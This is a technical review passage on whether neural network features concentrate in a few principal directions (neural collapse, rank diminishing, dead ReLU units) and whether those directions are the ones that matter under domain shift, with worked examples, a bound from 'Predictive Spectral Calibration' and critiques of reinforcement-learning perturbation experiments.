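The number of directions depends on how the targets vary, not just on how many there are. In one of Rangamani and Unal's datasets, the targets are four timings of the same computation on a graphics processor. These are so closely related that they vary along roughly one dimension, and the features collapsed to one direction instead of four. There is no full theory for the deeper layers yet. For classifiers with more than two classes, the natural multi-layer version of the unconstrained features model has solutions of even lower rank that do not show neural collapse.

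### Composition of layers

Stacking layers can reduce dimension even without training. Feng, Zheng and colleagues, in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), base their argument on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly. For two layers f₁ and f₂ in sequence, the chain rule gives

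J(f₂∘f₁) = J(f₂) J(f₁)

The rank of a product of matrices cannot exceed the rank of either factor. Adding a layer therefore never increases the rank of the Jacobian or the intrinsic dimension of the features. A layer loses dimensions if its input can move in some direction without changing its output, as happens when ReLU units receive negative inputs or the weight matrix has low rank.

Like Schulte and Rügamer's theorem about Lipschitz maps, Feng and colleagues' first result does not limit the number of principal components. Feng and colleagues also show that if the layers' Jacobians are independent random matrices of the same size, all but a limited number of the network Jacobian's singular values become exponentially small relative to the largest as depth grows. The network then maps small neighbourhoods of inputs to nearly flat, low-dimensional sets. But a trained network's layer Jacobians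 are not independent random matrices, and the features of a whole dataset extend well beyond one small neighbourhood.

Feng and colleagues then tested trained ImageNet networks. Full Jacobians took too much computation, so they used derivatives with respect to a 16 × 16 patch at the centre of the image. They found that the rank of these partial Jacobians fell with depth in convolutional networks, transformers and networks made of fully connected layers. They also counted how many principal components of the final features each network needed to keep 95% of its accuracy.

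| Network | Units in the final feature layer | Components for 95% of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 149 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 131 |
| GluMixer-24 | 384 | 199 |
| ResMLP-S24 | 384 | 196 |
| Swin-T | 768 | 344 |
| ViT-T | 192 | 109 |

These numbers measure neither intrinsic dimension nor the concentration of variance, although Feng and colleagues treat them as estimates of intrinsic dimension. If 1,000 classes were perfectly collapsed, a random 131-dimensional subspace of the 999 dimensions they span would contain only 13% of the variance. It would still separate almost all the classes, because 1,000 distinct points usually stay distinct when projected onto 131 dimensions. So the ResNet-50 result is compatible with widely spread variance.

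They also found that this ResNet-50's score for "hamster" is close to a weighted sum of its scores for a few other classes, with broccoli weighted most heavily. This suggests that the network is far from full collapse. In a fully collapsed network, a picture of a hamster would get the same low score for every other class, so no such approximation would be possible.

### ReLU units that stay at zero

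When a ReLU unit outputs zero for every training image, its derivative is also zero, as *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) explains. The training error then no longer changes the unit's weights, and the unit is "dead" unless changes in earlier layers make its input positive again. Each dead unit removes one dimension from the space available to the features.

*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) reviews earlier findings that an input mean far from zero leaves many units dead at the start of training. High learning rates can kill more units later in training, even when the inputs are centred.

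*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the share of dead units in one layer rose sharply late in training, from 14% to 24% on CIFAR-10 and from 20% to 56% on CIFAR-100. Most of these units, however, were dead for some classes and active for others. Such a unit still varies across the dataset, so it doesn't lower the rank the way a completely dead unit does.

Dead units explain only part of the low ranks that Adachi and colleagues measured, since many of the active units are redundant as well.

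### Effective rank during training

The gradient of the error suggests why learning itself concentrates variance. In a regression network with one output, the derivative of the squared error ½(w·zᵢ + b − yᵢ)² with respect to a feature vector is

(w·zᵢ + b − yᵢ) w

For every input, the error signal that reaches the feature extractor points along the head's weight vector w. In a classifier with C classes trained with cross-entropy loss, the error signals span at most C − 1 directions of feature space. Feature variance tends to build up in these directions. The features also move in other directions because all inputs share the same weights, but the error has no term that removes variance that doesn't affect the head's output.

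Measurements by Li and Xu (2026) show features concentrating during training. In fully connected networks on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10, effective rank fell sharply after a short initial phase, and fell faster and further in larger networks. Li and Xu scale the features by the size of the weights before computing the rank, so some of this change could come from the weights and not from the shape of the feature spectrum.

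*Flat oceans* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing the spread within classes to the spread between them. Networks with each of three nonlinear activations developed concentrated features during training, while a control network without nonlinearity showed no comparable concentration. A linear network can discard directions, but it cannot bend a scattered class into a tight cluster.

The training data probably matter as well. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a particularly severe loss of effective rank in classifiers trained on images from a single domain.

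### Predicted and measured ranks

If regression collapse were complete, a network with one output would have features of rank 1. Adachi and colleagues measured much higher ranks, such as 14 for the ResNet trained on SVHN, 76 for the age network and 503 for the vision transformer. The results conflict most clearly for age estimation on UTKFace, where both studies of regression collapse report that features collapse to a single direction.

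The choice of measure may explain most of this. The collapse studies measure how much variance lies outside the first direction, whereas rank counts every direction with nonzero variance, however small. If the first direction has 99% of the variance and 75 others share the remaining 1% equally, the participation ratio is 1.02 and the effective rank is 1.10. The features are then almost on a line, but the algebraic rank is 76.

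Even the rank of this spectrum depends on the tolerance. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues counted a PCA eigenvalue only if it exceeded the largest eigenvalue times the number of eigenvalues times 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, the machine epsilon for single precision. With 2,048 units, that threshold is 0.024% of the largest eigenvalue. Each of the 75 small eigenvalues is about 0.013% of the largest, so the rank is 1. With the double-precision epsilon, the rank is 76.

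Incomplete training is another plausible explanation, since Andriopoulos and colleagues trained their robot networks for 200,000 to 1.5 million epochs (passes through the data), while Adachi and colleagues trained their ResNets for 100. But Rangamani and Unal also trained for 100 epochs on UTKFace, with the same nominal weight decay as Adachi and colleagues (0.0005), so the number of epochs does not explain the difference. Training may still account for some of it, because the two 100-epoch studies used different optimisers and ResNets.

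A small amount of variance can also remain in other directions after features collapse. At the learning rate and momentum that Rangamani and Unal used on UTKFace, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by at most about 2% over the whole run, so it is unlikely to have erased the other directions. More probably, variance along the age direction grew until the rest was a small share of the total. Adachi and colleagues started their age and head-angle networks from ImageNet classifiers, whose features vary in many directions, and some of that variation may remain. The ResNet they trained from scratch on SVHN has the lowest rank of all, though its task and architecture also differ.

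The same explanations could apply to their ten-class classifiers, which have ranks of 64 and 86, whereas full collapse would give a rank of 9. The eigenvalues would show how close each of these networks came to collapse, which can't be determined from the ranks alone.

### Collapse and new inputs

Papyan and colleagues measured neural collapse on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) repeated the measurement on test images from the same distribution. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the training features collapsed but the test features did not. Larger training sets made the test features cluster more tightly and the training features less tightly.

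Hui and colleagues also explain why full collapse on test data is unrealistic. If every test image landed on its correct class mean regardless of training set size, training on ten images would be enough to produce the best possible classifier. A weaker version allows images to land on the wrong class mean, but it still requires the network to map a continuous range of images to C separate points, which ordinary networks are unlikely to do.

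The C − 1 count therefore does not limit the features of unseen images. A test feature equals a class mean plus some deviation, and collapse on the training set does not determine the size or direction of that deviation. Test features may still be highly concentrated, but this has to be measured separately. Collapse also does not determine how accurate the network will be on new data. Hui and colleagues note that a network could collapse perfectly on its training set and give random answers elsewhere, while *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* proves that collapse and vanishing test error can occur together for some well-separated data.

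Under distribution shift, it matters whether the low rank comes from the data or from the weights. If the last layer of the feature extractor has a weight matrix of rank r and no activation follows it, the features of every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the training set, lie in the same r-dimensional affine subspace. Rangamani and Unal found that stronger weight decay can lower the rank of the weight matrices, but they measured stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with low stable rank can still have many small non-zero singular values, so a large enough change in a layer's input can still noticeably change its output along the corresponding directions.

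The guarantee does not hold if the features are low-rank only because the source images produce no variation in certain directions. For instance, a ReLU unit that is zero on every source image can become active on a target image, so the target features vary along an axis where the source features had zero variance.

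## When a small subspace implies a small set of sensitive directions

Suppose the features of a network vary mostly within a principal subspace of K dimensions. It is tempting to conclude that a change of domain can harm the network only through those K directions. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The source features vary mainly along K directions.
2. The head's output depends mainly on those directions.
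3. The change of domain moves the features mainly along those directions.
4. Therefore, the loss of performance arises along those directions.

The first premise implies neither the second nor the third. Principal components depend only on the source features, not on the head's weights w or the shift vector δ. However concentrated the features are, the head could have all its weight along v_D, the direction of least variance, and the shift could also point along v_D. In a trained network, the head and the features develop together, so they may well be related, but that relation has to come from training.

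### The output change along each direction

The mean output is w·μ_s + b on the source domain and w·μ_t + b on the target domain, where μ_s and μ_t are the mean feature vectors. The constant b cancels, so the mean output changes by w·δ, with δ = μ_t − μ_s. Splitting δ into its parts (v_k·δ)v_k along the principal components gives

Δ = w·δ = Σ_k (w·v_k)(v_k·δ)

This is exact, and the sum runs over all D directions. Each term is the output effect of one direction, the head weight along it times the shift along it. There are now three yardsticks for how much a direction matters:

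- shift energy: (v_k·δ)²
- standardised shift: (v_k·δ)/√λ_k
- output effect: (w·v_k)(v_k·δ)

Only the output effect involves the head, and only the standardised shift involves the source variance. They can rank the same directions quite differently. Take the earlier example with eigenvalues 8, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and add a head and a shift:

| Direction | Source variance | Head weight | Shift | Shift energy | Standardised shift | Output effect |
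|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 8 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| v₂ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| v₃ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| v₄ | 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Total | 10 | | | 4.35 | | 1.32 |

The first two directions account for 95% of the variance and 97.7% of the shift energy, but only 53% of the output change. The last direction, with 1% of the variance and 2% of the shift energy, produces 45% of the output change. If its head weight were zero, the total output change would fall to 0.72, and the first two directions would produce 97% of it. The features and the shift are the same in both cases, so analyzing the features alone could not distinguish them.

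Percentages like these only make sense when the terms have the same sign. If the shift along v₄ were −0.3, its effect of −0.6 would nearly cancel the 0.72 from the other directions, leaving a total of 0.12. A small change in the mean output can therefore result from large effects that cancel. In this example, an adaptation method that removed only the shift in the first two directions would move the total from 0.12 to −0.58, a larger change in magnitude.

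For a head with one output, only movement along w changes the output, so the last layer has exactly one sensitive direction, whether or not the features are concentrated. A classifier with C classes has at most C − 1, because only differences between scores affect the decision. The set of sensitive directions is therefore small whenever the number of outputs is small, but it may or may not lie inside the principal subspace. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) avoids this question by splitting features according to the singular vectors of the head's weight matrix instead of the variance.

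Using the split of the head and features into principal and residual parts, the output change is

Δ = a·m + w⊥·δ⊥

where a and m are the coordinates of the head and the shift inside the principal subspace, and w⊥ and δ⊥ are their residual parts. The second term vanishes if either w⊥ or δ⊥ is zero. Either the second or the third premise would therefore be enough on its own to confine the mean output change to the principal subspace, if it held exactly. When both hold only approximately, the residual term is at most ‖w⊥‖‖δ⊥‖. In the example, this limit is 2.01 × 0.32, or about 0.64, and the actual value is 0.62. The shift lies almost entirely in the principal subspace, but the head's weights do not.

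There is also some evidence against the third premise. *Don't forget the nullspace!* (Idnani, Madan and colleagues, 2023) links failures of image classifiers on new domains to test data in the null space of the source features.

Some output changes are correct, so a change in output doesn't by itself show a loss of performance. If the people in the target photographs are ten years older on average, an age estimator's mean output should rise by ten years. This can happen under covariate shift because the average label can change. The mean output may also stay the same while individual predictions get much worse. The formula shows where the change in the mean output comes from, but measuring how much of that change is error requires labelled target data.

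### Important directions with little variance

Statisticians have known for decades that a low-variance direction can be important. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) argued against discarding low-variance components before fitting a regression. One example is predicting the height of the cloud base, which depends on the humidity near the ground. The surface temperature minus the dewpoint, the temperature at which the air would be saturated, is a good measure of this humidity. The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, so their difference varies much less than their sum. If they have equal variance and correlation ρ, the difference accounts for (1 − ρ)/2 of the total variance, which is 0.5% at ρ = 0.99. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, Jolliffe found that the last component was approximately this difference. It accounted for 0.4%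 of the variance but was easily the most important predictor of the cloud base.

Jolliffe's examples use measured variables, whose variances have nothing to do with the prediction task. Variance can also be a poor guide to a feature's importance when a network learns its features for the task. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to make two yes-or-no classifications of the same binary inputs, one a linear function of the inputs and the other highly nonlinear. It made both perfectly on held-out data, using a linear head on the same penultimate layer. But the linear classification accounted for over 50% of the feature variance, and the nonlinear one for only about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) introduced this measure, which is the R² of a linear regression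 that predicts the features from a classification's value.

In this network, the head may even put more weight on directions with less variance. Suppose each classification moves the features along its own single direction, and the variance is ten times as large along the easy direction as along the hard one. To separate yes from no by the same margin in both outputs, the head needs √10, or about 3.2, times as much weight along the hard direction. A shift along the hard direction then has about 3.2 times the output effect of an equally long shift along the easy one. The real network probably uses several directions for each classification, so the ratio is only illustrative.

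Variance also depends on training history. When the researchers trained the network on the hard classification first, the gap in variance narrowed. Two networks that compute the same functions can therefore have different principal subspaces.

### What training does to the head weights

A head can also keep weight along a low-variance direction that is useless for the task, because gradient descent hardly changes it. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solve the learning of a linear network exactly. If we treat the features as fixed and centred, their result applies to the head, and the weight w_k = w·v_k along each principal component develops independently of the others:

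w_k(t) − w*_k = (w_k(0) − w*_k) e^(−λ_k t) + (ε_k/√λ_k)(1 − e^(−λ_k t))

Here w*_k is the correct weight, t is training time in suitable units, and ε_k comes from noise in the training labels.

The first term is the error from initialisation, which decays at a rate proportional to the variance. In the example, when 1% of the initial error along v₁ remains, about 94% of the initial error along v₄ still remains. The weight never changes along directions with no variance. Advani and Saxe call the span of these directions the frozen subspace.

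The second term is the error from fitting noise, which grows towards ε_k/√λ_k. For noise of the same size, it ends up about nine times as large along v₄ as along v₁. This is where the standardised shift is useful. A shift along v_k multiplies the weight error, so after long training the resulting output error is

(ε_k/√λ_k)(v_k·δ) = ε_k × standardised shift

In the example, v₄ has only 1% of the variance but 57% of the total squared standardised shift. If noise in the head weights is the main concern, v₄ is the most dangerous direction, whatever its correct weight.

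Neither kind of error does much harm on source data, because the features vary little along these directions. Test accuracy on the source domain is therefore a poor check on the weights involved.

Dead ReLU units are the clearest case in real networks. The gradient for a unit's head weight is the output error times the unit's activation, so once the unit is dead, the training error no longer affects that weight. If a target image then activates the unit, the output changes by an amount that depends partly on random initial values.

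Weight decay can prevent this if it has enough time to work. With a penalty of strength c on the squared weights, and no label noise, the best weight is

w_k = w*_k λ_k/(λ_k + c)

For c = 0.1, the head keeps 99% of the correct weight along v₁ and 50% along v₄. It gives zero weight to any direction with no variance. *Minnorm training* (2018) shows the benefit in deep linear networks, where ordinary gradient descent left the initial weights in the frozen subspace unchanged and generalised worse. An algorithm that also minimises the size of the weights eventually matched a network whose frozen-subspace weights the researchers had pruned by hand.

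In a deep network, the features change while the head learns, so a direction with no variance at the end of training may have had high variance earlier. Joint training can also support the second premise. For example, under complete regression collapse with one output, the features vary only along w, so w⊥ is exactly zero for K = 1.

### Variance and head weight in trained networks

Adachi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the second premise. They computed the correlation between the variance λ_k and the size of the head weight |w·v_k| across the 100 principal components with the largest eigenvalues. The correlation was 0.79 in the SVHN network, 0.92 in the UTKFace age network and 0.78 in a Biwi Kinect network that estimates the pitch of women's heads. It is −0.58 in the worked example, which is therefore a much less favourable case.

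Still, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the head has little weight in the residual subspace. The SVHN features have rank 14, so 86 of the 100 directions have essentially no variance, and the correlation largely reflects the contrast between a few directions and all the others. If five directions had variance 1 and head weight 1, and the other 95 had no variance and head weight 0.2, the correlation would be exactly 1, but the 95 directions would contain 43% of the head's squared length. The correlations also leave out the remaining 1,948 directions of each network. Reporting ‖w⊥‖² as a share of ‖w‖² for several values of K would be more informative.

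Adachi and colleagues also found that giving more weight to directions with larger head weights during adaptation raised R² by at most 0.006. They explain that the gain is small because the directions with the most variance already tend to be the important ones. However, their weighting factor is 1 + |w·v_k|, so the gain would also be small if the head weights were much smaller than 1.

The results for language models look very different. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected the activations between blocks 3 and 8 of GPT-2, a 12-block model with 768 dimensions, onto their leading principal components. The table shows the effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

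| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Discarding a thousandth of the variance tripled the perplexity. Salfati attributes this to importance being spread broadly across directions, where a direction's importance is its variance times the model's sensitivity to it. But Salfati also reports that sensitivity is roughly uniform across directions, which would make importance about as concentrated as variance. That is inconsistent with the measured perplexities. This may be because Salfati measured sensitivity with small random perturbations, which may not predict the effect of removing hundreds of directions at several layers.

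These activations are also several nonlinear blocks away from the head, so their variance can be unrepresentative of the vectors the head receives. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, another small language model, the first principal component held about 93% of the variance in the early middle layers and 64% after the last block, but only 6% after the final normalisation. The linear head receives the normalised vector, so measuring just before normalisation would greatly exaggerate the concentration in this model. Salfati's result is strong evidence against using variance as a guide inside a language model, but much weaker evidence about the final feature vectors.

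For a linear head, variance times sensitivity has an exact form on source data, where direction k contributes (w·v_k)²λ_k to the output variance. In the example, v₄ contributes 20% of the output variance on the source domain but 45% of the output change under the shift. So a measure of importance that is correct on source data can be wrong for the target domain.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports such a problem in transformers trained on balanced brackets and code completion. The researchers simplified the models' internal representations with tools such as dimensionality reduction. The simplified models matched the originals more closely on data like the training set than on tests of systematic generalisation. Sometimes they failed where the originals generalised, and sometimes they generalised better. So even if the top K directions reproduce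 a model's output on source data, the second premise may not hold in a new domain.

### A bound on the change in mean output

Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound in *Predictive Spectral Calibration* that covers both subspaces at once. They model the source features as Gaussian, with the top K eigenvalues Λ inside the principal subspace and the same variance τ, the average of the remaining eigenvalues, along every residual direction. They model the target features in the same way, but with their own means, covariance Σ and residual variance. Let 𝒟 be the symmetric KL divergence between the two models, a measure of how different two distributions are, added up over both subspaces. Then

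|Δ| ≤ √(2𝒟) · √(aᵀΛa + τ‖w⊥‖²)

The first factor measures the mismatch between the domains and the second measures the sensitivity of the head.

The proof starts from Δ = a·m + w⊥·δ⊥ and defines four quantities:

A² = aᵀΛa, B² = τ‖w⊥‖²

x² = mᵀΛ⁻¹m, y² = ‖δ⊥‖²/τ

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |a·m| ≤ Ax and |w⊥·δ⊥| ≤ By. Applying the inequality once more gives

|Δ| ≤ Ax + By ≤ √(A² + B²) √(x² + y²)

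It remains to show that x² + y² ≤ 2𝒟. The divergence inside the principal subspace is

½ mᵀ(Λ⁻¹ + Σ⁻¹)m + ½ tr(ΛΣ⁻¹ + ΣΛ⁻¹ − 2I)

The trace is nonnegative because r + 1/r ≥ 2 for every positive r. The term with Σ⁻¹ is also nonnegative, so the divergence is at least ½x². The same reasoning gives a lower bound of ½y² for the residual subspace, and adding the two bounds completes the proof.

The factor A² + B² is the variance of the output on source data according to the model, and the factor x² + y² is a total squared standardised shift. The bound therefore limits the change in mean output to √(2𝒟) standard deviations of the source output.

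In the example with K = 2, A² is 1.58 and B² is 1.01, so the sensitivity factor is 1.61. If the target covariance equals the source covariance, 𝒟 is 1.07 and the mismatch factor is 1.46. The bound is the product of these two factors, about 2.35, while the actual change is 1.32. The bound includes a factor of √2 to allow for targets with a different covariance. When the covariances are equal, 𝒟 is exactly x² + y², so the √2 is unnecessary and the same steps give a bound of 1.66.

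The residual subspace contributes 39% of the squared sensitivity and 38% of the squared mismatch, although it holds only 5% of the variance and 2.3% of the shift energy. A loose upper bound can't show that these directions do harm, but it doesn't justify ignoring them either. To neglect the residual terms, we would need to know that w⊥ or δ⊥ is small, which depends on the second and third premises.

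### Changes in spread and in the meaning of features

A new domain can also change the spread of the features while leaving their mean in place. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, analyse this for linear models that have more input dimensions than training examples and fit noisy labels exactly. Suppose the target domain multiplies the variance of the top k directions by α and that of all the others by β. Under certain conditions on the source spectrum, the error due to label noise is, up to constants,

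α(k/n) + β(n/R_k)

where n is the number of training examples and R_k is the participation ratio of the remaining eigenvalues. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, the first coefficient is 0.01. If R_k is 10,000, the second is 0.1, so changes in the low-variance directions matter more. The top directions dominate only when R_k exceeds 100,000. In this model, low-variance directions become harmless when there are enough of them with similar variances, because the fitted noise is then spread thinly. Their share of the total variance does not appear in the formula.

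Mallinar and colleagues tested the theory with linear classifiers on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Blurring the test images reduced the variance and improved accuracy, while adding noise increased the variance in the tail and lowered accuracy. The theory's conditions rarely hold for the last layer of an image network, which typically has a few thousand units and is trained on many more images than that. Mallinar and colleagues also found that networks with fewer input dimensions than training examples did not follow the linear theory closely, although "beneficial" shifts still did less damage than "malignant" ones.

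All of this assumes covariate shift. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) studies the case where the distribution of inputs stays the same but their relation to the label changes. It solves ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, in the limit of many dimensions and examples. In one version of the model, half the features have ten times the variance of the other half, and both halves contribute equally to the label.

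Write β for the correct weights on the source domain and β′ for those on the target domain. With no training data the model's weights are all zero, and with unlimited data they equal β, so the target errors are

no data: Σ_k λ_k β′_k²

unlimited data: Σ_k λ_k (β_k − β′_k)²

Suppose the low-variance features lose all connection to the label in the target domain. As the amount of training data grows, the error starts and ends at half of the original signal but dips in between. It dips because the model needs less data to learn the high-variance weights, which are still correct, than the low-variance weights, which are now wrong. If the high-variance features lose their connection instead, the error starts and ends at the same values but peaks in between.

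Which directions are sensitive therefore depends on the amount of training data. A model trained on little data depends mostly on high-variance features, as the second premise requires. With more data, it also learns to use low-variance features if they carry real signal, so the premise becomes less accurate.

The same pattern appeared in classifiers trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images. The researchers split the pixels of the test images into principal components and shuffled the low-variance components between images, so that those components no longer matched the labels. When they shuffled most of the components, classifiers trained on more data were less accurate than those trained on less. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on learned features in the penultimate layer of a deep network.

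## Where changes of domain move the features

A new domain could move the features along directions in which the source features already vary, or along new ones. Finding out which is more common requires measurements on trained networks.

Some of the most detailed measurements come from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) studied agents that choose actions from images and often perform much worse when the scenery changes. They conclude that changes in appearance move the features mostly along the leading principal components of the training features.

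### Changing the appearance of a game

Zelezetsky and colleagues built a simple platform game, LSP-Env, in which the agent runs to the right past gaps and walls. A convolutional encoder turns each image into a feature vector with 256 entries, and a policy network with two hidden layers uses this vector to choose an action. Because this policy head is not linear, the formula w·δ for the output change does not apply.

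They trained the agent with a fixed appearance, froze the encoder and collected two sets of features. In the training set, the agent's position and the layout vary while the appearance stays the same. In the evaluation set, the game state stays the same and only one aspect of the appearance varies: the background, a set of distractors that look like the agent, or the agent itself.

When the domain changes, the mean of the features along the i-th principal component of the training features changes by Δμᵢ, and the variance changes by Δλᵢ. The shift energy is the sum of the (Δμᵢ)², and the variance-shift energy is the sum of the (Δλᵢ)². The table gives the share of each that lies along the first ten components. It includes later tests on simulated control tasks with video backgrounds. Some of these tests used DINOv2 as a frozen encoder.

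| Change | Encoder | Training variance in first ten | Shift energy in first ten | Variance-shift energy in first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Convolutional | over 88% | 87.5% | nearly all |
| Distractors | Convolutional | over 88% | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| Agent's appearance | Convolutional | over 88% | 85.2% | 99.4% |
| Video, pole and cheetah tasks | Convolutional | 90–94% | 94–98% | about 100% |
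| Video, robot opening a door | DINOv2 | 82% | no figure | 99% |
| Mildest video, pole and cheetah tasks | DINOv2 | 77–79% | no figure | 94–98% |

The first three rows are weaker evidence than they look. They might have looked much the same if the appearance had not changed, because the two sets of features also differ in the state of the game. Suppose every evaluation image were the same ordinary training frame. The "shift" would then be the difference between that frame's features and the training mean. The first ten components explain 88% of the variance in the training features, which means that, averaged over frames, 88% of the squared length of such differences lies along those components.

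The variance-shift energy has the same problem. With a single repeated frame, every evaluation variance would be zero, so Δλᵢ would equal −λᵢ and the share of the first ten components would be

(λ₁² + … + λ₁₀²) / (λ₁² + … + λ₂₅₆²)

The first component holds about 60% of the training variance and the next nine about 28%, which puts this share at 99% or more.

Other figures in the paper suggest that this matters in practice. When the background changed, the variance along some intermediate components, such as the 27th and 34th, seems to have grown by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.1, while their share of the total variance grew by a factor of 7 to 11. For both to be true, the total variance must have fallen to about a fifth, presumably because the game state no longer varied. Zelezetsky and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the state understates the evaluation variance, but they attribute the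 mean shifts to the background alone. They also report that a few leading components gained variance, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A cleaner test would render the same game states with both backgrounds and average the differences.

This problem affects the replications less, because the task state apparently varies in both sets of features. One replication used Procgen, a collection of arcade games with computer-generated levels. In five of its games, the first ten components held most of both energies when the agent moved from its 200 training levels to new ones. The result was clearest with video backgrounds. With a convolutional encoder trained on the task, the first ten components held 94–98% of the shift energy, slightly more than their share of the training variance. This is probably the paper's best evidence that a realistic change of appearance can move features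 mainly along directions in which they already varied during training.

DINOv2 behaved similarly under mild changes, but under the strongest video changes a growing share of the variation fell outside its first ten components. The effect was weaker in the convolutional encoder, and Zelezetsky and colleagues suggest that training on the task helps preserve the dominant subspace. That may be right, but the two encoders also differ in architecture and size.

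The first ten directions can also hold a high share of the shift energy but a small share of the standardised shift. If the energy along each direction were proportional to its variance, all 256 directions would have the same standardised shift, and the 246 outside the first ten would hold 96% of its squared total.

### Do the two sets of features share a subspace?

Zelezetsky and colleagues also ran PCA separately on the evaluation features and compared the first 100 components of each set. The cosine was 1.0 for the first principal angle, about 0.9998 for the 11th and about 0.995 for the 31st. Only the last few angles were large, and they involved components with negligible variance.

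Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 256-dimensional space would have a first cosine of about 0.98, so the first measured cosine is almost no evidence of overlap. The 31st would be about 0.77, so the measured 0.995 is evidence that the subspaces overlap more than chance predicts. Fixing the game state can't explain this overlap and, if anything, makes it more surprising, because the evaluation features vary only with appearance and still use the directions that encode positions and layouts.

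A subspace of 100 dimensions is broad, so the angles do not show that the new variation lies in the first ten. The alignment may also come from the encoder's weights rather than from these particular changes of domain. If the encoder's final linear layer stretches a few directions much more than the rest, the features of almost any image will vary mostly along those directions. Running the same comparison with an untrained encoder would help show how much of the alignment comes from training.

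Inverting every colour introduces variation outside the dominant subspace, and so does changing the background, the distractors and the agent together. Replacing only the background introduces no new dominant directions, even though it alters about 90% of the image. So the number of altered pixels is a poor guide to whether features will leave the subspace.

### Adding noise along the leading components

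If appearance changes push features along the leading components, an agent trained with noise in those directions should cope better. Zelezetsky and colleagues turned this into a training method called Latent Space Perturbation. At regular intervals, the method runs PCA on recent features. When it updates the policy, it replaces the feature vector z with

z + Σᵢ p √λᵢ εᵢ vᵢ

where each εᵢ is a standard normal random number and p sets the strength. With p = 0.9, the noise along each chosen component has 0.9 times the standard deviation of the features. The sum covers the first four components in LSP-Env and only the first in the other environments.

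The method raised the peak average return in LSP-Env by up to 20%. It also beat the same learning algorithm without noise in all five Procgen games. When a simulated robot arm had to open a door, the average reward was about 20, compared with 13 without noise. The advantage shrank under colour inversion and combined changes, where less of the shift lies in the perturbed directions.

For comparison, they added independent noise with variance 1 to all 256 features, and the agent did worse than with no noise. They take this to confirm that the benefit comes specifically from the high-variance directions.

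The two kinds of noise were not matched in power (expected squared length). The unscaled noise has a power of 256, while the scaled noise has a power of p² times the variance along the first four components. The appendix gives variances of 0.5 to 1.2 for components that each hold between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the total variance, which implies a total between 500 and 12,000. At p = 0.9, the scaled noise would then have a power of at least 240 and possibly several thousand. Greater overall power therefore probably does not explain why the unscaled noise failed.

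A more likely reason is the direction of the noise. Noise of size 1 is trivial along the first component, whose standard deviation would be at least 17, but it is ten standard deviations along a component with variance 0.01. Most of the harm therefore probably came through low-variance directions, which suggests that the policy uses them. If so, the result counts against the idea that the output depends mainly on the leading components. Alternatively, the noise may only have slowed learning, since a new policy network starts with random weights on every direction.

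It would have been more informative to also test noise of the same power in four random directions, and noise of 0.9 standard deviations along low-variance components. Without these comparisons, the benefit could come from a general regularising effect of noise. Some of it could also come from choosing the best settings, because the strength p follows a schedule during training and Zelezetsky and colleagues report results for the best schedule in each environment. In a separate test with the maximum strength fixed at 1.0, the mean return after nine million steps ranged from 14 to 56 across six schedules.

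They made one direct measurement of how the policy responds to a leading component. In each Procgen game, they moved the features by 0.9 standard deviations along the first component and computed the KL divergence between the action probabilities before and after. The divergence was 0.062 in Heist and between 0.005 and 0.017 in the other four games. A divergence of 0.005 limits the change in the probability of any set of actions to 5 percentage points, and 0.062 limits it to 18. So in some games the policy hardly responds to the direction with the most variance. They did not report the same measurement for lower components, which would show whether the policy is more sensitive to them.

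### Class first, domain later

Work on image classifiers seems to suggest the opposite. In *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization*, Thomas, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tried to make a classifier adapt to different domains without knowing which domain each training image came from. They assumed that the first few principal components of the features mostly reflect the class, later ones the domain, and the last ones noise.

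Their method starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tunes it for one epoch and removes the head. It then runs PCA on the features of all the training images, drops the components with the largest and smallest variance, and clusters the images by the remaining components. The clusters serve as substitutes for the missing domains. For each image, the classifier receives the mean of the nearest cluster as an additional input.

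Thomas and colleagues tested the assumed order on PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They skipped the first 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 16 or 32 components, took the next 256, and trained a small network to predict either the class or the domain from them. Class prediction became much worse as they skipped more components. Domain prediction gradually improved as they skipped the first few, and then declined slightly.

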